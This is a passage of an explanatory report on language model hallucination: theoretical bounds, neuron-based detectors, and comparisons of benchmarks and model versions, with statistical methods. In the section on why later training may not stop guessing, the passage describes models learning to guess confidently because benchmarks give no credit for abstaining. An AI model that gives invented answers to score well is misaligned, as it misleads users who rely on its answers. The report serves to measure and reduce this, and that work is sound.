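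They also connect generating text to a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random false ones. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "accepted" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. If the model accepts 10% of the false statements, each has a probability above 1/F, so together they make up at least 10% of what it generates. If it rejects valid statements that are common in real text, a calibrated model has to put the same amount of probability on other rejected statements, which are mostly false. Adding the two effects gives

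error rate ≥ 2 × share misclassified − (valid statements / F) − miscalibration.

If false statements far outnumber valid ones, a calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of the statements will therefore generate errors at least about 20% of the time. Anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart can raise the error rate. Kalai and colleagues list several possible causes, including missing information, models that are poorly suited to a task, problems that are too hard to compute, unusual prompts, and mistakes in the training text.

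### Why later training may not stop the guessing

Developers could train a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that is 10% sure of its answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that says when it doesn't know.

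"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a scale of 1 to 10, but its rules could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

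If both arguments are right, a general tendency to guess will produce different failure rates for different kinds of fact. Suppose a model lacks 2% of the facts it needs for questions about capital cities and 40% of those it needs for questions about local officials. If it guesses whenever it lacks a fact, and every guess is wrong, its hallucination rates are 2% and 40%. If new grading rules led it to abstain in half of those cases, the rates would fall to 1% and 20%, but the second would still be 20 times the first.

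### What the argument leaves open

Kalai and Vempala point out that their argument doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Most articles and books appear several times in the training text, in other papers' reference lists, library catalogues and authors' web pages, so the minimum rate of fabrication for references should be low. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. The argument also doesn't explain errors about a document the user has supplied, since the model could check its answer against the text.

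The calculations assume training text without errors, no more than one fact per document, and a world that doesn't change. Errors in the training text would probably raise the hallucination rate, but relaxing other assumptions could lower it. The simplest version of the argument assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, but a person who eats at the same café every day is predictable, and a model could learn the habit. Kalai and Vempala also accept that having several facts in one document might reduce hallucinations in a way their bound doesn't account for.

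The bounds do not show that hallucinations are inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. Later training can also make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before that training and worse after it.

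The explanation based on grading is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues argue for it from incentives. They did not train one model under each grading system and compare the results. Models also respond differently to any such pressure. In Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results, for example, GPT-5.5 abstained far less often than Claude Opus 4.7. Developers' choices probably matter a great deal.

Outsiders can't easily test the prediction about facts seen once, because most companies keep their training text secret. As a rough substitute, researchers could count the web pages that mention each fact and check whether hallucination rates rise as that number falls. The higher fabrication rates for less familiar mental disorders fit the prediction, but three disorders are far too few to test it, and those rates are for references rather than facts in general.

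### Looking for a common signal inside models

Researchers can also look for a shared cause by examining what happens inside a model when it hallucinates. A model's basic units, called neurons, each compute a number from the numbers they receive. Gao and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in one part of a model were enough to predict whether it would hallucinate on general-knowledge questions. Changing these neurons' activity also changed the model's over-compliance, its tendency to go along with requests when it shouldn't.

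*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether the neurons that predict a model's errors in one domain also predict its errors in others. The researchers gave five open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 1,000 questions in each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. For each model and domain, they trained a detector to predict wrong answers from a small set of neurons, then tried it on the other domains.

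Vaddi and Vaddi scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The detectors averaged 0.783 in the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 in the others, and the drop appeared in all five models. The researchers conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different subjects.

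Detectors trained on code scored only 0.585 even on other code questions, so they had little to transfer. These weak results don't explain the drop across domains, though. Leaving code out gives averages of 0.823 within a domain and 0.590 across domains, a slightly larger gap than with code included.

A more serious problem is that the domains differ in task as well as subject. The general-knowledge questions ask for a fact, the finance task asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the code task asks whether a program has a security flaw. Subject and task are therefore confounded, as in the example of law and medicine. Transfer between domains was best from science to law (0.722) and from law to science (0.698). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects use structured reasoning, but a simpler explanation may be that both tests are multiple choice.

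They also counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. A model that labels a neutral sentence as positive has misjudged it but hasn't invented anything. The detectors may therefore have learned to recognise several kinds of mistake, only some of which are hallucinations. A few detectors did much worse than chance in a new domain, with one scoring 0.210. This could happen if a detector had learned to recognise a particular answer, such as "yes", that was usually wrong in one task and usually right in another.

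The choice of neurons was not very stable either. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained the same detector from different random starting points, on average only 47% of the neurons chosen in one run were also chosen in another. This instability could explain some of the differences between domains. Some of the test sets were also small, with as few as 26 answers.

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) kept the task the same and got a very different result. The researchers trained detectors on the internal activity of six models as they answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. They also used HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. Their detectors relied on broader measurements of internal activity than the activity of single neurons. The next table averages the results over all six models and both directions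 of transfer.

| Study | What changed between training and testing | Score without the change | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Subject, and usually the task | 0.783 | 0.563 |
| Alansari and colleagues | Set of questions, both in Arabic | 0.713 | 0.687 |
| Alansari and colleagues | Language, with the same questions | 0.732 | 0.605 |

Testing the detectors on a different set of Arabic questions barely lowered their average performance, and for four of the six models, the detectors did better on HalluScore after training on TruthfulQA than after training on HalluScore itself. This suggests that the signal they detect is at least partly shared across question sets. Vaddi and Vaddi also cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found that detectors trained on simple true and false statements could judge more complex ones, though these involved similar kinds of knowledge.

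Alansari and colleagues compared sets of questions, not defined subjects, so their results don't show that the signal extends from, say, history to law. Their labels came from GPT-4o, so the detectors may have learned some of its grading mistakes. HalluScore also contains few correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. Phi-4-mini's scores suggest that only about nine of its 206 test answers were correct, so its results could easily change with a different sample.

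The bottom row of the table shows why these experiments may not reveal whether errors share a cause. The detectors transferred poorly between languages even though the questions were the same. It seems unlikely that translating a question usually gives the model a completely different reason to get it wrong. More probably, the same kind of error looks different inside the model when it works in another language. So when a detector fails in a new subject, the errors there may still have a familiar cause but produce a different signal. Different causes could also produce the same signal. For example, gaps in the training text and confusing questions might both leave a model uncertain, and one detector could pick up the uncertainty in both cases.

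Changing the suspected neurons is a better test of cause. Vaddi and Vaddi did this in three of their models, switching the neurons off or increasing their activity up to threefold. The error rate changed by less than one percentage point in every condition, and none of the changes was statistically significant. These neurons can help predict errors, but there is no evidence that they cause the errors. The earlier result from Gao and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it concerned over-compliance rather than factual accuracy.

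A better experiment would test every task in every subject, for example by asking for a fact, a multiple-choice answer and a summary in each of law, medicine and history. It would count only false or unsupported statements as hallucinations and record abstentions separately. If detectors transferred between subjects within each task but not between tasks, Vaddi and Vaddi's results would probably reflect the format of their questions. If detectors failed to transfer between subjects even within the same task, the case for subject-specific signals would be much stronger. The experimenters could then change the neurons behind each signal and see whether the model hallucinated less.

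## What benchmarks show across subjects and tasks

Most hallucination benchmarks focus on one task, such as recalling facts from memory, summarising a supplied document or writing a long answer using web search. Together they cover many tasks, but their designers choose questions, grade answers and count failures so differently that the rates are hard to compare.

### Recalling facts from memory

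AA-Omniscience tests models' factual recall without search. Jackson and colleagues chose six domains whose industries account for 44% of US wages: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the 6,000 original questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, and revised or removed ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 rewrote it to be about a Privy Council case from 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from several developers to make sure the set was difficult enough.

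Difficult questions help rank strong models, but the results describe performance on expert questions, not typical ones. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score, with 36% correct. GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about 49% of all questions. Most models of that time clearly failed often on hard questions without search.

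For the October 2026 revision, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, and added new ones. The revised test has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it only because the questions changed.

On the revised test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most knowledgeable model, with 68% correct and a net score (the new name for the index) of 46. It therefore got about 22% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score, got about 5% wrong, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. So even on hard questions, some leading models no longer fail often.

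The benchmark's main weakness, apart from its deliberate difficulty, is that all the questions are in English and many sources come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues also warn that questions written by GPT-5 could favour models from the same family, but GPT-5 itself scored poorly at launch, so any such advantage was probably small.

SimpleQA Verified is a smaller test of the same ability. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google published it in 2025. They started from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI had collected partly because GPT-4 struggled with them. They removed duplicates, corrected wrong reference answers and balanced the topics, which left 1,000 questions. A language model grades the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at launch, 55.6.

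That score isn't an error rate. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers among all questions and correct answers among attempted ones. If a model attempts a share t of the questions and answers a share c correctly, the score is

2c / (1 + t).

Two models can both score 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified but give wrong answers at very different rates. A model that attempts every question and gets 55.6% right answers 44% of the questions wrongly. A model that attempts 60% of the questions and gets 44.5% of the total right answers only about 16% of the total wrongly. The benchmark can therefore support a claim about how often a model fabricates information only if the tester also publishes the number of wrong answers. Its questions are mostly trivia, which limits what they show about professional subjects.

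HalluLens, from Bang and colleagues, includes short questions based on Wikipedia, requests for longer answers, and questions about things that don't exist, such as the invented Hong Kong bookstore. Software writes new questions for each round of testing, so developers can't simply train a model on the answers. For the short questions, the hallucination rate covers only those a model attempts, and Wikipedia is an unusually easy source for models because its articles are widely copied online. The questions about nonexistent things test something ordinary recall questions can't, because the only good response is to say that the thing is unknown. A high rate on them is evidence of a specific pattern of failure, but may be weak evidence of how models handle questions about real things.

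### Subjects within one benchmark

AA-Omniscience covers enough subjects to measure how widespread failures are, but its published results mostly show which model is best in each subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, ranked seventh in the science domain and sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model based on the field they work in.

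This is good evidence that models have different strengths, but it doesn't show how much any one model's failure rate varies across domains. A model could lead in both law and health while getting 40% of the legal questions wrong and 10% of the medical ones. Readers can't use the published chart to compare a model's failure rates across domains, because it colours each domain separately, from best score to worst, and because it shows the index, which combines knowledge with hallucination.

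A very high overall rate does reveal something about spread, even without results for each topic. Suppose no topic has a failure rate above 80%, and a share f of the questions belongs to topics with rates above 5%. The overall rate can then be no higher than

0.8f + 0.05(1 − f).

GPT-5's 49% failure rate requires f, the share of questions from such topics, to be at least 59%, so its failures were widespread within the original test as well as frequent. Claude Fable 5.1's 22% on the revised test requires an f of only about 23%. Gemini 4 Carbon's 5% could be spread evenly or concentrated in a handful of topics.

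The revised test is also less precise for individual topics. Its 3,000 questions average about 71 per topic, half as many as before. If a model gets 22% of a topic's questions wrong, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Removing easy questions can also hide real differences between subjects. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 1,000 ordinary questions about law (20%) and 50 of 1,000 about health (5%). The tester then discards questions the model answered correctly until 500 law questions and 125 health questions remain. The model now fails on 40% of each set, and the fourfold difference has disappeared. Artificial Analysis did not filter its questions in exactly this way, but any difficulty filter can have a similar effect. Equal failure rates on a filtered test are therefore weak evidence of equal rates in ordinary use.

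### Working from a supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, asks models to summarise articles. Its own grading model, HHEM, scores each summary on how well the article supports it, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, but Vectara reports each model's answer rate separately.

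DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* describes its current dataset as more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words. That is a useful range of lengths, but the company hasn't released the articles or the latest version of its grader, so outsiders can't check whether a low hallucination rate comes from accurate summaries or from errors the grader missed.

An earlier version of the leaderboard shows how much this could matter. Researchers at Vectara later built a second grader, FaithJudge, a language model that is given examples of hallucinations that people have labelled before it judges a new answer. The next table compares two models' hallucination rates on the old leaderboard, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, with their rates in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

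| Model | Old leaderboard, August 2025 | FaithJudge leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 1.2% | 11.9% |

The rates differ by a factor of ten or more. If the change of grader explained all of this, the old grader would have detected only about one in sixteen of o3-mini-high's hallucinations. That seems too low even for a weak grader, so the difference in tasks probably contributed. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the old leaderboard covered only summaries, while the FaithJudge leaderboard also covers answering questions from documents and turning structured data into text. The two effects can't be separated without results from both graders for the same answers. The models also swapped ranks, but the gap between them on the newer leaderboard is too small to mean much.

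All 12 models on the poster had hallucination rates above 5%, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. By that threshold, their failures were frequent even though they were given the source text. The old leaderboard would not have supported that conclusion for either model in the table. A claim that models rarely hallucinate in summaries therefore needs a human check of the grader.

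FACTS Grounding, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues at Google published in 2025, uses 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to about 32,000 tokens (the text fragments that models read). The tasks include summarizing, answering questions and rewriting, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Three models from different developers grade each answer. They first reject answers that don't address the request, then check whether the document fully supports the remaining answers. The first step stops a model from scoring well by giving vague answers with nothing to check. But it also means an answer can fail without containing a hallucination, so subtracting the score from 100% overstates the hallucination rate.

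*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a University of Hong Kong study by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese, with separate scores for avoiding factual errors and for staying faithful to a given document. Most models did better on faithfulness. This supports the idea that the task matters, and it extends the evidence beyond English. But the two kinds of error need different test questions, and the factual questions may have been harder, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers' summary of the results also ranks models without giving failure rates, so it doesn't show whether either kind of error was frequent.

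### Long answers, with and without search

The effect of search is easier to see when one developer runs the same prompts with and without it. OpenAI did this with three sets of prompts for long answers. Two come from LongFact, which Wei and colleagues released with their SAFE grading method. One asks about general concepts and the other about particular things, such as people, places and events. The third set is the biography prompts from FActScore. The table gives the range of rates across the models.

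| Prompts | Without web browsing (seven models) | With web browsing (five of them) |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.8% to 5.9% | 0.6% to 4.5% |
| LongFact, particular things | 1.1% to 9.6% | 0.8% to 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% to 37.7% | 1.0% to 5.7% |

Without browsing, every model had its highest rate on biographies, between three and sixteen times its rate on concepts. This pattern probably arises because a concept such as inflation appears in many documents, while a minor actor's date of birth may appear in only a few. With browsing, the rates for the three sets were much closer together. OpenAI left two of the seven models out of the browsing test, so their absence could explain part of the fall in the highest rates. However, the lowest rate on biographies also fell, from 3.7% to 1.0%.

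These results come from the developer's tests of its own models, released in 2024 and 2025. Long-answer tests like these usually report the share of claims that are false, so even at a 1% rate, many responses can contain an error.

Even with web search, hallucination rates were much higher on HalluHard, which Fan, Delsad and colleagues published in 2026. The benchmark starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and computer code, then continues each conversation with follow-up questions. Models have to cite a source for their factual claims. The grader finds and opens each cited source, including PDFs, and checks whether it supports what the model wrote. The best system when the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

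HalluHard's 30% and OpenAI's 1% to 6% could both be right. HalluHard uses deliberately difficult questions, and a true claim can fail if the cited page doesn't support it. A model can also repeat an early mistake later in the conversation. The result is good evidence that failures were frequent in demanding research conversations, even with search. It is weaker evidence of how widespread they were, because four hand-picked areas are too few to represent professional work in general.

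The FACTS Leaderboard (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) extends FACTS Grounding and tests models on recall, web search, questions about images and answers based on documents. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with an average of about 69%, but its scores ranged from about 46% on images to 84% on search. The scores measure correct or well-supported answers, so the missing 54% on images includes incomplete answers and abstentions as well as false statements. The results therefore support the claim that performance varies a great deal by task, but not that hallucination rates vary by the same amount.

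### Tools for lawyers

Legal research products were an early test of whether access to a professional database would stop models from inventing things. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put just over 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Some questions were ordinary legal research, some concerned rules that differ between places, and some were based on a false premise. Legal experts graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

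The products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. With about 200 questions, the margins of error are roughly five to seven points. Access to documents seems to have helped, but failures were still frequent. In many of them, the product cited a real case that didn't support its claim, so a lawyer who only checked whether the case existed would have missed the problem. The researchers tested the products in 2024, so the rates describe them as they were then. The study covers only law and includes questions likely to cause mistakes, so it doesn't show how widespread failures are in other subjects.

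A newer test uses Harvey's 120 legal tasks, which cover 24 areas of practice. Artificial Analysis checks each document an AI system produces against the files supplied with the task, and gives no credit if the document contains a material hallucination. This is closer to what a law firm needs than a set of short questions, but the headline score isn't a hallucination rate, because a document can also fail by leaving out a required point. The score also can't show which kinds of legal work are most prone to fabrication, because each area has only about five tasks on average. Showing that would require more tasks and the number of documents in each area that failed the hallucination check.

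### A 37-fold gap that may come from the labels

HalluScan appears to offer the strongest evidence that hallucination rates vary across domains. In it, Cherif reports rates of 93% for science, 74% for general questions and 2.5% for common sense. Each rate is based on 200 answers, with four small models each answering 50 questions.

The domain names are misleading. The "science" questions come from TruthfulQA, which includes many misconceptions outside science. The "common sense" questions come from ARC-Challenge, which uses multiple-choice questions from school science exams, so that domain could reasonably be called science too. The models also had to write their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions but only choose from a list on ARC-Challenge, where a random guess is right about a quarter of the time.

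These differences don't fully explain the 2.5%. Three of the four models made no errors on the multiple-choice questions, and the fourth, SmolLM2, made all five. The models have only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and models that small usually get far more of these questions wrong. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would have about a one in 70,000 chance (0.8⁵⁰) of getting all 50 right, and it is even less likely that three such models would all do so.

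Grading errors are a more likely explanation. Software labelled the answers by comparing them with the answer key, and Cherif acknowledges that nobody checked the labels against expert judgement. If the software looked for the correct letter anywhere in a response, for instance, it would pass a wrong answer containing the word "a". On TruthfulQA, it could have failed correct answers worded differently from the reference.

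Another possible sign of bad labels is that three of HalluScan's six hallucination detection methods tended to give correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. Cherif attributes this to the behaviour of small models, but it could also happen if many of the labels were wrong. A person could settle the matter by reading the 600 answers, which would take a few days. Until somebody does, the 37-fold gap is not good evidence that hallucination rates differ between subjects. At most, it shows that failure rates can look very different when the question format and labelling method change.

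### When benchmarks disagree about the same models

The Hong Kong evaluation ranked two versions of GPT-5 first and second, with the Claude 4 Opus models close behind, and HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* gives the same order. But on AA-Omniscience at launch, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

The choice of denominator doesn't explain this reversal, because GPT-5 gave a larger share of wrong answers than Opus both among all AA-Omniscience questions (about 49% against 31%) and among attempted questions (about 56% against 46%, ignoring partly correct answers). Differences in the tasks and instructions are more likely explanations. The Hong Kong ranking includes faithfulness to the context, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test. AA-Omniscience uses very hard questions and tells models to admit when they don't know,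 so a model that guesses too readily does badly. The language also differed, and Claude 4.1 Opus is a slightly later model than Claude 4 Opus. A buyer who wants a model to summarise Chinese documents could reasonably choose differently from one who wants a model to answer expert questions from memory.

The rate can also change within a single developer's test. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its launch post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI changed the figure to 2% within about three hours. It also lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Astra had the lower rate in both versions of the post, but Sol's rate went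 from about three times Astra's to almost five times.

Artificial Analysis' results from the same week look much worse for Astra. Jackson and colleagues list it with the highest index, 44, but not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, the third of which was at 13%. Astra's rate was therefore at least about 13%, and given its index, this means it answered at least 6% of the questions incorrectly. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 2%, because a model can fail far more often on hard questions without search than on prompts its developer chose. But neither figure can be treated as GPT-6 Astra's overall hallucination rate.

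Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991 between scores on public and private questions for the 86 models it had tested by the October 2026 revision. This is reassuring about the public questions, but both sets come from the same benchmark. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether models that do well on a benchmark of factual recall also tend to do well on one of summarising.

OpenAI's tests of long answers allow a slightly broader comparison. Without browsing, the correlation between the seven models' rates on questions about particular things and on biographies is about 0.97, mostly because two weak models have high rates on both. Without those two, it drops to about 0.5, though five models are too few for a reliable estimate. These are also similar tasks from one developer, so the correlation between quite different tasks could easily be lower. To measure it, a researcher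 would need to run several dozen models, with the same versions and settings, on both a recall test and a document test.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The next table lists the main differences between five of the tests.

| Test | What the rate or score measures | How the testers chose questions | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | Filtered for difficulty | A language model with reference answers |
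| Vectara's leaderboard | Unsupported summaries among those written | Articles of varied length | The company's own grading model |
| HalluHard | Claims that are false or lack support from the cited source | Chosen to be hard, with follow-ups | A language model with web search |
| Stanford legal study | Answers that are wrong or misuse a source | Written to test known weaknesses | Legal experts |
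| HalluScan | Wrong answers among all answers | Samples from three existing tests | Software that matches answers |

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 recall questions correctly, gets eight wrong and abstains on two. By AA-Omniscience's definition, its hallucination rate is 80%, because it gave wrong answers to eight of the 10 questions it didn't get right. The same model then writes 100 summaries, and five of them, or 5%, contain a hallucination. The average of the two rates is 42.5%, but only 13 of the model's 200 answers were bad, or 6.5%. A range such as "between 5% and 80% of answers are hallucinated" is just as misleading, because no more than 8% of the model's answers were bad on either test.

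In this example, the problem is easy to fix because the counts are available. A reader can recalculate both rates with all questions in the denominator, then weight each task by how often people use it. The other differences are harder to correct. If one tester discarded the easy questions, nobody can recover the rate on the original set without knowing how many were discarded and how the model did on them. If two graders have different error rates, somebody has to check a sample of each grader's judgments by hand. If one test counts claims while the other counts responses, the reader needs to know how the false claims were distributed among the responses.

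Comparing categories within one benchmark is therefore a better way to judge how widespread failures are than comparing benchmarks. The comparison should use the same model, denominator and grading rules. OpenAI's three sets of long-answer prompts come close to this, and results differ much more across the sets without search than with it. Comparing AA-Omniscience with a summarisation test changes almost everything at once, so it is unclear how much of even a very large gap comes from the task.

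## Comparing one model version with the next

Developers often announce that a new model hallucinates less than the last one. A tester who can still run both versions can check this claim more precisely than they could compare results from two benchmarks, because everything in the test except the model can stay the same.

### Running both versions on the same prompts

1. Choose the prompts and the grading rule before running either version. Leave out prompts that somebody picked because the old version failed on them, since they favour the new one.
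2. Run both versions within a few days of each other, with the same system prompt, search access and reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it answers). Timing matters most for models with search, because web pages change.
3. Mix the two sets of answers, hide which version wrote each one, and give them all to the same grader.
4. Record the two results for each prompt side by side.
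5. Run the old version a second time and count the prompts where the result changes. This shows how much variation to expect from chance alone.

Suppose a tester puts 1,000 prompts to both versions and gets these results.

| | New version hallucinates | New version does not |
|---|---|---|
| Old version hallucinates | 40 | 60 |
| Old version does not | 35 | 865 |

The old version fails on 100 prompts and the new one on 75, so the hallucination rate falls from 10% to 7.5%. As with the matched pairs in the small-town test, only the 95 prompts where the results differ count. McNemar's test divides the difference between the two counts by its standard error:

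z = (60 − 35) / √(60 + 35) = 2.6.

If the two versions had the same true rate, a value at least this far from zero would occur in about 1% of tests. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two rates as coming from separate samples, the standard error would rise from 0.97 to 1.26 percentage points and z would fall to 2.0, which is borderline. With pairing, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.6 to 4.4 points.

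Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both versions. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, both versions would fail on only seven or eight of the same prompts instead of 40, and pairing would not help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, a tester needs about 1,200 prompts with pairing, or about 2,000 for each version without it.

Two versions rarely make exactly the same claims, so a tester who counts false claims has to pair by prompt instead. If D is again a response's false claims minus the number expected from the average rate, and the versions made n_old and n_new claims in total, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

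√(sum over prompts of (D_new / n_new − D_old / n_old)²).

### An overall fall that hides a rise

The new version could still be worse in one category. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 prompts concerned case law, one of the test's ten categories.

| Prompts | Only the old version fails | Only the new version fails | Both fail | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case law (150) | 5 | 20 | 15 | 13.3% | 23.3% |
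| Everything else (850) | 55 | 15 | 25 | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| All (1,000) | 60 | 35 | 40 | 10.0% | 7.5% |

The overall fabrication rate fell by a quarter between versions, but the rate on case law rose by three quarters. If 70% of a law firm's requests concerned case law, the firm's fabrication rate would rise from about 12% to 18%.

To find such a rise, the tester should run the paired test in each category and correct for the number of categories. In case law, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, just under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.5% for ten tests. The tester can also check directly whether the change differs between case law and everything else. The rate rose by 10 points in case law and fell by 4.7 elsewhere. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, since it is 14.7 points with a standard error of about 3.4.

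When a category has few prompts, a significance test can miss a real decline between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses an exact version of McNemar's test to compare how often GPT-5.5 Instant and its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, avoid forbidden content. On extremism, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.943, which OpenAI did not mark as significant. The published scores fit a set of 53 prompts, so the new version probably failed on three prompts where the old one had failed on none. An exact paired test can't reach the 5% level unless the results change on at least six prompts, so a change on three couldn't have been significant even if the decline was real. When a developer reports no significant change in a category, it helps to check how large a change the test could have detected.

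Comparisons between versions can also produce false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares two models in simulated use across many kinds of fault. It uses a 10% significance level and does not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the changes it reports may be due to chance.

### OpenAI's published rates

OpenAI has published hallucination rates for several generations of its models. The first four rows below come from a 2025 OpenAI chart that used real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on. The last three come from a later test, as reported by the website Aigazine, that used prompts meant to resemble real conversations.

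| Test | Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 chart | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| 2025 chart | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| 2025 chart | GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| 2025 chart | GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Later test | GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| Later test | GPT-5.1 thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| Later test | GPT-5.2 thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In the first test, GPT-5 thinking's share of wrong claims was 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its responses had a major error. It achieved this while still making nearly as many correct claims per response, averaging 7.2 compared with 7.7 for o3 and 6.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 main averaged only 5.9, so shorter answers may explain part of its lower error rate per response.

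The newer o3 had a slightly lower fabrication rate per claim than GPT-4o but a higher rate per response, probably because it made about one more claim in each response.

GPT-5 thinking appears in both tests, and its results show that the tests aren't comparable. Its rate per claim was four times lower in the second test, while its rate per response was about 50% higher. Comparing GPT-5.2's results in the second test with GPT-5's in the first would therefore suggest that OpenAI's models had got worse per response (from 4.8% to 5.8%) but improved more than fivefold per claim (from 4.5% to 0.8%). The fair comparison is within the second test, where GPT-5.2 had 27% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5 and 21% fewer responses with a major error.

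GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so a newer model is not always more accurate. The best-known example is from April 2025, when OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, its test of facts about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%, so a user who looked only at accuracy would have considered it an improvement. If all four figures are shares of the whole test, o3 left only 8% of the questions unanswered, compared with 37% for o1, and its additional attempts produced 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

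From GPT-5.5 onwards, the published comparisons mostly use conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. Taken literally, the first figure means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI may have meant that 23% fewer of the claims were wrong.

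On that second reading, longer answers can explain the gap between the two figures, as OpenAI suggests. Suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response and got 5% of them wrong, with independent errors. About 40% of its responses would contain an error. If GPT-5.5 got 3.85% of its claims wrong but made about 12.6 claims per response, the share of responses containing an error would fall by only 3%. Each answer would then contain almost as many false claims as before, and more true ones.

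GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model from May 2026, was tested more broadly, on conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI reported significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, especially the last.

Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations and was significantly less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. The second measure is new. It helps check whether a known mistake is gone, but a model can avoid that mistake and make a different one. The report no longer includes the error rate per claim, so readers can't compare that rate with earlier versions.

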